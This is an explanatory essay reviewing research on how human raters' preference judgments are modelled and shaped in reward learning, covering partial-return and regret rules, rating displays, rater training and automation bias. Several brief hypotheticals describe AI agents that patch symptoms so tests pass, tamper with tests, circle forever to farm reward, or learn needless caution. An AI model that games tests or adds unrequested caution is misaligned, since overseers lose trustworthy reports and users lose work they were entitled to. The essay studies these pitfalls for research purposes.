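The partial-return rule gives path B a probability of logistic(−1 + 3) = logistic(2), or about 0.88. The regret rule gives path A the same probability, logistic(2 − 0), so the two rules make opposite predictions of equal strength.

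The third rule uses the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

This is 0 for path A and −2 for path B, which is just regret with the sign reversed. The two rules always agree in a game without chance events. When luck plays a part, regret needs a more general formula, which adds up the cost of each decision:

regret = sum over all moves of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

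Q*(s, a) is the van's expected total if it takes action a on square s and makes the best decisions afterwards. Regret depends only on the van's decisions, while the change in expected return also depends on how those decisions turned out.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) introduced the regret rule and shows the difference with an example. A player can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the better choice and V*(start) is 0.5.

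| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, won | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, lost | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

People who judge by results rank winning first, the safe action second and losing last. People who judge decisions rank the gamble above the safe action even when it loses. If the prize were 9 points instead of 11, the gamble would be a bad bet and people who judge decisions would rank it below the safe action, but the ranking by results would stay the same. An algorithm that receives only consistent rankings of results therefore can't determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

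### What goes wrong when the rules don't match

Most people would probably choose path A, since it heads for the goal. An algorithm that assumes partial return treats this choice as evidence that A's three moves earned more than B's, which is false. Under the true point values, its formula gives the choice only a 12% chance. To make the choice more probable, the algorithm will move its estimates away from the true values, for instance by undervaluing coins.

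Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in the delivery game and found that the regret rule predicted them better than partial return did. Agents trained on the assumption that people choose by regret also tended to perform better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what an algorithm learns if it assumes partial return when people choose by regret. The algorithm learns the advantage of each action, meaning how much the action loses compared with the best one, and uses this as the reward. The mistake can be fairly harmless, because an agent that always picks the action with the smallest loss behaves well.

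Partial return has another weakness that matters for the training experiment. If the algorithm wrongly infers that each move earns 1 point instead of losing 1, every three-move route gains 6 points, 2 per move, and the differences between routes stay the same. Comparisons between routes of equal length therefore can't reveal the error. But an agent that earns a point for every move will avoid the goal and drive around forever. To rule this out, raters need to compare some routes that end early with others that don't.

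But the regret rule assumes that raters can recognize the best decisions. *SP3O* (2026), which presents a method for training directly on such comparisons, proposes a compromise that assumes raters can picture how the agent they are watching would continue, but not that they know the best possible play.

Work of this kind looks for a rule that better describes how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit a given rule. They argue that any rule will describe people imperfectly, and that a developer might still prefer a particular one because it makes the learning problem easier or needs less data.

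### Putting the score on the screen

In the first experiment, online workers learned the game by driving the van on practice maps. While they practiced, everyone saw the van's score, the best possible score from the start, the best score still possible after their moves, and the difference between those two best scores. This difference, labeled "opportunity cost", is the same as regret. All the raters therefore knew about both score and regret before they compared any routes.

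The researchers then randomly assigned the raters to three groups. Each person compared 35 to 50 pairs of routes, answering "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 people saw each route's partial return, broken down into its parts. A second group of 43 saw each route's regret and the two best-possible scores used to calculate it. The control group of 42 saw only the routes. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers.

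The raters still used the scores they were shown. In the control group, 48.6% of answers matched what a strict partial-return rule would choose, compared with 75.3% in the group that saw partial returns. For regret, the figures were 55.9% in the control group and 75.8% in the group that saw regret. The probability of the answers under the logistic version of each rule also showed a significant shift toward the displayed score.

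The partial-return display also changed what raters paid attention to. In the control group, answers depended partly on whether a route left the van in a better or worse position. This mattered much less to raters who saw partial returns, although the map still showed where the van ended up.

The researchers then tested whether the shifted answers made better training data. They split each group's answers into training sets of various sizes and counted how often these led to near-optimal agents. When the algorithm assumed partial return, the partial-return group's answers produced near-optimal agents more often than the control group's, except with the largest training sets, where the two were equal. The regret display had a similar benefit when the algorithm assumed regret. These comparisons are based on reading the performance curves, without a significance test.

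The gap in matching answers may be partly due to which routes each group saw. The researchers collected data in two rounds, and in the second, one route in each pair ended early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' original counts of 64 people for partial return, 65 for regret and 50 for the control group include both rounds. The second round supplied 46% of the pairs in the partial-return group but only 21% in the control group. A route that reaches the goal earns 50 points, so choosing it is natural and also matches partial return. In the extreme case, if every second-round answer matched the rule and the display had no effect, the different mix of pairs alone would raise the matching rate from 49% to about 65%. The mix's actual contribution is probably smaller, and it can't explain the full rise to 75%.

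The researchers also removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or ever preferred a route that ended at a sheep. They lost the discarded data and don't know how many people they removed from each group. A careless rater who simply copied the displayed score would never choose the sheep, so the sheep check may have removed more careless raters from the control group.

### Did the display just teach people the game?

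Seeing the scores might have given raters a better understanding of the game's point values without changing how they chose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that the two effects may overlap but give two reasons to think that better knowledge played a small part. First, they kept answers only from people who had passed the comprehension test. Second, if one display had mainly taught people the point values, that group's answers should have fitted both rules better than any other group's. Instead, the partial-return and regret rules each best fitted the answers of the group shown that score.

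The second reply is convincing for partial return. Adding up the rewards of three moves is easy, and the control group had practiced with the same scores, so people learned little from the display that they couldn't work out themselves. If their answers changed, it was probably because seeing the number changed what they thought the question was about.

The regret result is harder to interpret. To calculate regret, a person has to find the best route from two different squares, and the game is designed to make that difficult. Some people in the control group may have wanted to choose the better decision but failed to see which one it was. The regret display would then have helped them apply a rule they already held. Better knowledge of the best routes would raise agreement with the regret rule in particular, so the pattern of fits can't rule out this explanation.

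### Training raters and rewording the question

A developer needs the true reward function to calculate partial return or regret, but that function is what the ratings are supposed to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore describe the display as a proof of concept. They also tested training raters and changing the question's wording, neither of which requires showing the true scores during rating. The table shows how often answers matched a strict version of the target rule, and whether they led to near-optimal agents more or less often than the control group's answers did.

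| Method | Target rule | Control group | With the method | Near-optimal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | more often |
| Score on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | more often |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | less often |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | more often |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | more often |
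| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | more often |
| Question wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | more often |
| Question wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | more often |
| Question wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | more often |
| Question wording, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | mixed |

The training experiment had 10 people in each group. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs of routes, so differences in the mix of pairs could not affect the comparison. The training groups learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (the quantity in brackets in the regret formula). They practiced on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them showing which answer the rule required. The instructions also warned each training group against using the other rule. For example, the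 partial-return group learned not to choose a route just because the van looked likely to score more later.

Both kinds of training shifted answers significantly toward the target rule, but the researchers also changed the question. They asked the control group which path they preferred, and asked the partial-return group which path had the highest score so far, which is a question about arithmetic. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the changed question.

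For partial return, the agents got worse even though the raters followed the rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to routes with equal lengths. They had created most of the routes in this experiment from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a route that ended early. To test their explanation, they added 50 artificial comparisons between a route that reached the goal early and one that didn't, labeled using the true rewards. Agents trained under the partial-return assumption then did better with every group's data. This supports the explanation, but a real project couldn't fix its data this way because it wouldn't have the true rewards needed for the labels.

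In the original training experiment, an algorithm that assumed partial return often did best with data from people trained to use regret. With larger training sets, their answers led to near-optimal agents more often than answers from people trained to use partial return, so a closer match between people and algorithm was not the best predictor of a good agent in this case. The finding about advantages may explain this result, though the researchers left that for later work.

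A follow-up tested whether training carries over to a new setting. Another 30 people took the same lessons, or the control version, in the delivery game and then compared routes in a spaceship game with different point values. Training in partial return carried over strongly. Training in regret had no measurable effect on people's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired, since they had learned a difficult calculation and then a second game. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant very easy to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The difference is statistically significant, but a score of 2.4 is weak evidence of exhaustion. The regret group also rated their ability to do the calculation lower, at 4.6 against 6.0, which seems a more likely explanation than tiredness. The researchers add that the control group's answers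 already fitted the regret rule fairly well, so there was less room to improve.

The agents trained on the regret group's answers still did better than those trained on the control group's. Greater conformity to the regret rule did not cause this, because the regret group's answers were no closer to the rule. Similar differences elsewhere in the table could also have causes other than conformity, including chance.

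The easiest method was to change a single sentence on the rating screen. Nine people in each group judged the same pairs. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes significantly raised agreement with partial return, by about 10 percentage points. The question about decision-making had no significant effect on agreement with regret.

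With nine people per group, even the significant result is fragile. The tests treat every comparison as a separate observation, but each person made about 50 and probably judged them in a similar way. If two of the nine had always followed the partial-return rule and the other seven had answered like the control group, that would explain almost the whole difference.

The last experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place on the map, so that regret and the change in expected return no longer agreed. With 10 people per group, neither new question shifted answers significantly toward its intended rule. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to encourage people to think about the change in expected return, but it significantly shifted answers toward regret. The wording apparently made people think about the quality of decisions, although an unexpected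 result in one small group could easily be due to chance.

Developers of language models also choose how to word their questions, and Coyne notes that technical reports often give little or no justification for these choices. The wording of the item being rated can also affect ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues asked 15 people to rate the harmfulness of two requests, each in two versions with the same meaning, and found an average difference of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Two pairs of requests can illustrate such effects but are too few to estimate how large they usually are.

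### Following a score and being right

In the worked example, a rater who follows the partial-return display will choose path B, which can lead to a final score of at most 42, even though path A could lead to 44. If the rater is supposed to decide which driver did better, the display makes the rater's answer worse.

Choosing B is helpful if the answer goes to an algorithm that assumes partial return. The algorithm will correctly infer that B's three moves earned more points, and with enough comparisons of the right kind, it can learn that heading for the goal earns more points in the end. But the same answer can be wrong as a final judgment, which would be a problem for a developer who collects ratings for training and later reuses them to report which system is better.

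The trained raters seem to have noticed the difference. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned in the delivery game, those taught the partial-return rule gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, while those taught the regret rule gave 6.3. Yet both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. Lambert lists whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question. In this small experiment, people largely followed instructions even when they had doubts about them.

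Raters can also follow a display too closely. Under the logistic rule, a 2-point advantage should win 88% of the time and a 50-point advantage practically always, and an algorithm can use such percentages to learn how large the differences are. If everyone simply picked the higher number on the screen, both would win 100% of the time, and the algorithm couldn't tell which advantage was larger. Knox and colleagues proved that in some tasks, no number of choices that always favor the higher partial return is enough to identify the best behavior. About a quarter of the answers in the display experiment still departed from the rule, so its raters were far from following the display that closely.

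The agents' improvement is better evidence of accuracy than the matching rate, because the researchers scored the agents by the true rewards. But the displayed scores also came from those rewards. A rater who copied them was passing the researchers' own numbers to the algorithm, and a computer could have labeled the routes without raters. Real projects would have to display an estimate, which might be wrong. No group in the experiment saw incorrect scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed an error or followed it just as readily.

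Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues agree that the display is impractical, and argue that the other two methods are usable in real projects. Rewording the question requires no knowledge of the rewards, and training can use a practice task whose rewards the developer knows. Their results only partly support this argument. Both methods worked for partial return, the rule people found less natural, but the evidence for regret is weak outside the game in which people learned it.

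For ordinary chatbot ratings, the choice between these rules makes little difference. A rater usually compares two complete answers to the same prompt. If the task ends with the answer, no further reward is possible, so V*(end) is zero for both. V*(start) is the same for both and cancels out, leaving only the difference in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful when language models make a long series of decisions.

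For example, suppose an AI agent is repairing a billing program, and a rater compares two stretches of work from the middle of the job. In one, the agent patches a symptom and several failing tests now pass. In the other, it finds the cause of the bug but hasn't fixed anything yet. Asking about immediate outcomes would favor the first stretch, while asking about decision-making would favor the second. Nobody has tested these questions on agent logs, and the experiments with the van suggest that the wording would have only a modest effect. But a developer who asks about decision-making and then trains on the assumption of partial return would teach the algorithm that finding the cause is worth more in itself than passing the tests.

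## Telling raters what their answers will teach the model

The scores in the delivery game described the routes people were comparing. A developer can also tell raters that a model will learn from their choice, how capable that model is likely to be, or what it has inferred from them so far. These implications concern the effect of a judgment on the model, unlike the calculated conclusions in Edwards's system. Raters who have that effect in mind may give the answer they want the model to learn from, even if it isn't their opinion of the item.

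### People who know they are training an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) looked for this effect in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, here $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should therefore accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

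Participants played 24 rounds as the responder. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 and came from an AI in half the rounds and from another person in the rest. The researchers told one group that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, this group saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI was learning from them. The control group heard nothing about training. Everyone received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer put 15 cents at risk.

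Among the 213 people analyzed, those who were training the AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the others did. The test statistics imply a fairly small gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. No difference was detectable for higher offers.

Self-interest could explain this result, since people who taught the AI to be fair could expect better offers from it later. A second experiment with 335 people therefore added a group whose AI would face only other participants. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group, by about 0.62 standard deviations among people who would meet the AI themselves and 0.69 among those who wouldn't. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, reports similar results from a further version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI.

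In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which covers five experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) also invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier kept the changed behavior, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

Participants' motives are less clear. The researchers didn't ask about them, according to WashU's account of the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). In it, Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the task may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The webcam icon is another possible cause, because people who feel watched may follow social norms more closely. Participants in the 2023 experiments also weren't told how the AI would learn.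 Depending on the kind of AI, rejecting a $2 offer could teach it to offer more or to reject such offers itself.

In three later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals, either their own or other people's, in a follow-up session. Participants who would make proposals to the AI themselves could profit twice from accepting a low offer, by taking the money now and by teaching the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers concluded that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculating what would benefit them.

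This may not carry over to ratings of language models, because a chatbot rater usually gives up no money by choosing one answer over another. But paid raters generally know that their work trains a model. If knowing this changes their answers, the change is already in the data, and the developer has no comparison group of raters who don't know.

### What the rater believes the agent can do

A rater who wants to teach an agent well has to guess what the agent will do with the lesson. Suppose a car can take a safe road worth 0 points or a cliff road. On the cliff road it must make one more turn, which earns 10 points if the car gets it right and loses 10 if it doesn't. If the car turns correctly with probability p,

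value of the cliff road = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

| Driver | Chance of turning correctly | Cliff road | Safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 95% | +9 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 30% | −4 | 0 |

The cliff road is best for the skilled driver and worst for the clumsy one. Suppose a rater compares two clips that both stop before the turn. The partial-return rule predicts a tie, because neither car has earned any reward yet. The regret rule assumes perfect driving from then on, so it favors the cliff road regardless of who is driving.

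Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, from which the point values come, propose a rule that depends on the driver the rater has in mind. Write Q(A) for the total that the rater expects if the agent takes action A and then behaves as the rater imagines it will. For two single actions from the same starting point, the rule reduces to

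P(A preferred to B) = logistic(α × [Q(A) − Q(B)])

where α measures how consistently the rater follows these estimates. With α = 1, a rater who pictures the clumsy driver picks the cliff road about 2% of the time, and one who pictures the skilled driver almost always picks it. Either can be a mistake. If the first rater is wrong about the driver, a skilled car learns to give up 9 points, and if the second is wrong, a clumsy car learns to take a road on which it loses 4 points on average.

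The problem arises because these clips teach the car which road to take but not how to turn. If raters could also compare good and bad turns, the car might learn to drive the cliff road safely.

Dandekar and colleagues define raters' ideal beliefs about the agent as those that lead to the best agent after training on the available comparisons, even if they don't accurately describe the agent as it is now. With unlimited error-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any behavior, raters should assume the agent will act perfectly. If the data are limited, or the agent's steering will always be imprecise, they should judge each action by how well the agent could perform at its best after training. Nobody can know this in advance, so the ideal is more a standard for comparison than an instruction raters could follow.

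Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the error in a rater's estimate of one action's value, and γ the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Then

loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

For example, an error of 2 points with γ = 0.9 causes a loss of at most 20 points. The proof assumes that raters always answer according to their beliefs and that training produces a model consistent with every comparison. The researchers extend the formula to several errors by using the largest one, but the resulting bound seems too low if two errors affect the same decision. A rater who undervalues the better action by δ and overvalues the worse one by δ can cause almost twice as much loss at that decision as a rater who makes only one of these errors.

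In a simulation, an agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 200 points while avoiding two cliff squares worth -200 points each. At each step, it had a fixed probability of moving randomly, which training couldn't change. A program acted as the rater and assumed an error rate that was sometimes wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

| Rater's assumed error rate | Actual rate 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
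|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, but the agent with a 10% error rate did better with a rater who assumed it made no errors. Among wrong assumptions, the one closer to the true error rate wasn't always better. For the agent with the highest error rate, assuming a 10% error rate gave a worse result than assuming none. For the agent with a 30% error rate, assuming no errors lowered the result by only about 0.4 points.

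### Changing what raters believe

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings by showing participants pairs of simulated driving videos. Both cars in each pair drove legally along the same route, but one took a faster approach that could go wrong if done badly, such as overtaking a slow vehicle, while the other stayed behind. Before rating, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Participants were told in the instructions that their answers would be used to improve a self-driving car.

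Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size was a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in a random pair with one person from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

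The result depends on heavy filtering. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention and quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight more to make the groups equal in size. They also analyzed only answers given with extremely high confidence. Since the introductory videos could have affected people's confidence, this filter may have kept different kinds of answers in different groups. Watching a crash might also make anyone more cautious, whatever they believe about the car they are rating. The researchers didn't train a car on the answers, so the study shows that preferences changed but not that they became more useful.

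Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them clips of its latest behavior during training. Clips are easier to understand than a technical description, but they show what the agent can do now, and raters should ideally consider what it could do after training. A rater who keeps seeing clumsy overtaking may keep rewarding the car that stays behind, and the agent may never learn to overtake.

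Labels that account for the agent's ability can also go out of date. If raters prefer that a coding agent ask before every change because it often makes mistakes, a developer who reuses those comparisons to train a more capable successor will teach it unnecessary caution. To avoid this, the developer would need to record what raters knew about the agent when they answered.

### Showing people what the system has inferred

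A developer can show raters what a system has concluded from their answers and let them correct it, instead of describing the agent to them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a system around a language model. In their main study, 21 people defined what "respectful" behavior meant for an agent gathering apples among other agents' orchards.

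Each person first commented on a few varied examples. The model then presented a hypothesis about which features the person was using, along with others to consider, and the person explained why these mattered or didn't. Anyone whose view had changed could go back and revise the earlier comments. Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure of, using

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

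so an example judged 55% likely to be respectful scored 0.9, and one judged 95% likely scored 0.1. The model finally classified new examples with the whole conversation as context.

After the dialogue, each person labeled 50 examples, and the researchers checked the model's predictions on 20 of them. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for respectful and disrespectful examples, was 68% with the dialogue and 59% for a similar system without it. In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 points.

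Revision probably contributed little, since only seven of the 21 people in the main study and one of the nine in the other went back to revise their comments. The model may have improved mostly because people's replies to its hypotheses gave it more information. But in interviews, several participants said that the suggested features had changed their definition of respect. That complicates the test, because people gave all their labels after the dialogue. If the system persuaded someone that collecting garbage was respectful, the test then counted its prediction as correct for matching a label it had helped to produce.

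The dialogue wasn't always the best way to learn someone's preferences. In the self-driving study, small neural networks trained on 30 labels from each person reached 79%, compared with 65% for the dialogue. In the apple study, where people disagreed more about the right answer, the same approach reached only 59%.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, ran a larger test with 400 people, who designed custom feeds for the social network Bluesky. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. They rated how important each preference was and could correct the interviewer before it wrote the final description. The other half wrote a second description themselves, with written advice to consider the same things.

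Participants then compared feeds built from their two descriptions, shown side by side in random order. Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the original and 23% had no preference. The interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the new feed and 50% in the original. Among people who only received written advice, preferences were split almost evenly and post ratings didn't improve significantly.

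For example, one person had asked for sports news without naming a sport. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the person was happy to lose the soccer posts that had filled the first feed. Other participants found their new feeds repetitive, because their detailed descriptions had excluded too much.

The interview seems to have changed people's standards as well as their descriptions. Interviewed participants rated even posts from their original feed lower than the other group did, and the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great in the group without an interview. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made people think harder about what they wanted. As in the apple study, people judged the result by those standards, so part of the new feed's success could come from criteria the interview had suggested.

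### A considered answer or a strategic one

When a rater changes an answer after learning what the model has inferred, the new answer may be a better-considered preference, or the rater may have chosen it strategically, for its effect on the model. Suppose a rater slightly prefers chatbot response A to response B, but A is flattering and the screen shows that the model has learned to reward flattery. The rater switches to B. The recorded label is the same whether the display drew attention to a flaw in A that the rater had missed, or the rater still prefers A and wants to steer the model away from flattery.

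People can reconsider their ratings even when those ratings won't change a model. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their own conversations with chatbots, then rate 71 of them again about 44 hours later, after an email that seemed related to the conversation. The ratings didn't update the chatbots. Trust scores changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what a chatbot said, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

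This is only suggestive evidence of how often people reconsider. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045) and was one of five comparisons. The study also had no group that rated the conversations again without a related email. If the first ratings were near the top of the scale, ordinary inconsistency would make most of the changes downward.

The ultimatum experiments give mixed support to the strategic reading. People changed their behavior when told that it would train an AI, as a strategic person would. But the change persisted after their behavior stopped training an AI, when a purely strategic change should have disappeared. Participants also passed up the chance to train an AI that would accept their own low offers. They may have been promoting fairness, acting out of habit or responding to a reminder about norms.

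A strategic answer isn't necessarily bad. A rater who thinks the cliff road shows better driving may still choose the safe road because a clumsy car will learn from the choice, and under Dandekar and colleagues' theory, the rater should. Strategic answers become a problem if the developer treats them as judgments of which driving is better, or if raters use them to steer the model toward different goals of their own.

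The most direct way to distinguish better understanding from strategic answering is to show all raters the same items in the same display, but randomly tell some that their answers will train the model and others that they won't. A preference that comes from better understanding should appear in both groups, while a strategic change should appear mainly in the group told that its answers will train the model. Each person should take part in only one condition, because the habit in the ultimatum game carried over to a later session.

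Another test is to vary what the display shows about the model's current state. Suppose a rater thinks a request deserves 70 out of 100 for harm, and the system averages ten ratings. If the other nine average 50, an honest answer gives a result of 52 and an answer of 100 gives 55, so exaggerating upward brings the result closer to 70. If the other nine average 90, an honest answer gives 88 and an answer of 0 gives 81, so exaggerating downward helps. Strategic raters should therefore move away from the displayed average, raters who defer to it should move toward it, and raters whose view doesn't depend on it should answer 70 both times. With an odd number of ratings, using the median instead of the average would remove the incentive to exaggerate, because moving from 70 to 100 can't raise a median that is already below 70.

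Exaggeration is harder to detect when raters choose between two answers, because a strategic rater can only pick the one they think is worse. A rating tool could ask both which answer is better and which one the model should learn from. If the replies differ, that would reveal strategic intent the rater is willing to admit. The developer could then use the first reply for evaluation and the second for training.

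Researchers can also test revised answers against later behavior, which doesn't rely on what raters say about themselves. If the revised answers reflect what people want, they should predict what people choose for themselves some weeks later better than the original answers do. Feeds suit this test well, because someone designing a feed for personal use has little reason to misstate a preference. Popowski and colleagues collected ratings in the same session as the interview, so they couldn't tell whether the new preferences lasted.

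## How much weight people give an AI prediction

A rater who sees a model's prediction has a second opinion on the item and has to decide how much weight to give that opinion.

People can give an AI's prediction too much weight, which is called automation bias, or too little, which has several names, including automation neglect. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of automation bias. Anchoring is a more general effect, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen, whatever its source. It can also lead people to give the AI's prediction too little weight, if they commit to their own estimate first and then adjust it too little.

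### The founding experiment on automation bias

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of simulated cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centered with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watch gauges for readings in the red zone, all at the same time. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were.

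The eight flights contained 100 events, and the table shows the average number each group handled correctly. The values for the 12 events where the aid failed are calculated from the averages in the report.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent about a real event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
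| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. People with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. One person followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

The aid still improved the total because it failed on only 12% of events. If people had kept behaving the same way, it would have stopped helping at a failure rate of about 20%.

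Participants estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so high trust in the aid does not explain their errors. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the researchers' suggested explanations: people save effort, work less hard when they share a task, and treat computers as authorities. It also describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

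*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, separates weak automation bias, in which people don't consult evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The student experiment can't distinguish the two, because a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds and people busy with the joystick may never have looked at it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, concludes that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't get rid of it. Someone rating chatbot answers usually has one task and more time, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how often raters would follow a wrong prediction.

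### A model with two weights

Counting errors shows that people followed bad advice, but not how much weight they gave to advice in general. A simple model measures this with two numbers:

final log odds = a × own log odds + b × AI's log odds

Without logarithms, the final odds are the rater's own odds raised to the power a, multiplied by the AI's odds raised to the power b. This assumes the odds were even before anyone looked at the item. If they weren't, b applies to the AI's odds divided by the starting odds, so that the base rate isn't counted twice.

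If the rater and the AI have independent evidence and both judge it correctly, the rater should give each judgment a weight of 1. Suppose each has evidence of 4:1 that an agent tampered with a test. Multiplying these gives 16:1, or 94%. A rater who gives the AI half weight multiplies 4 by the square root of 4 and gets 8:1, or 89%, which is too cautious.

But the rater and the AI may both be relying on the same line in the log. In that case there is only one piece of evidence, and the correct odds are 4:1, or 80%. A rater who gives both opinions full weight counts the line twice and reaches 94%.

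| How much of the AI's evidence is new to the rater | Correct answer | AI gets full weight | AI gets half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16:1 (94%) | 16:1 (94%) | 8:1 (89%) |
| Half of it | 8:1 (89%) | 16:1 (94%) | 8:1 (89%) |
| None of it | 4:1 (80%) | 16:1 (94%) | 8:1 (89%) |

Giving the AI's prediction half weight is right if half of the AI's evidence, measured in log odds, is new to the rater. Half weight makes the answer too extreme if less than half is new, and not extreme enough if more than half is. The same display, used in the same way, can therefore cause both errors on different items.

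### Radiologists who shared an X-ray with the AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists and estimates these weights for 68 of them. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Alongside the X-rays, the researchers showed them an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used no other patient information.

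Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't significantly improve their average accuracy. Showing them the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

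The average effect was zero because benefits in some cases offset harm in others. The display helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. It also helped when radiologists would otherwise have been unsure, but did harm when they would have been confident, and usually right, that there was nothing to find.

To estimate the weights, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists judged every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats to limit anchoring on earlier answers. Another 35 judged each patient without the AI and then with it. In the best-fitting model, the radiologist's own opinion had a weight of 0.88 and the AI's had a weight of 0.26.

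Giving the AI's prediction too little weight can't alone explain why showing it did harm, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. The best-fitting model therefore includes a second mistake, in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. Economists call this correlation neglect, and the radiology study uses the broader term signal dependence neglect.

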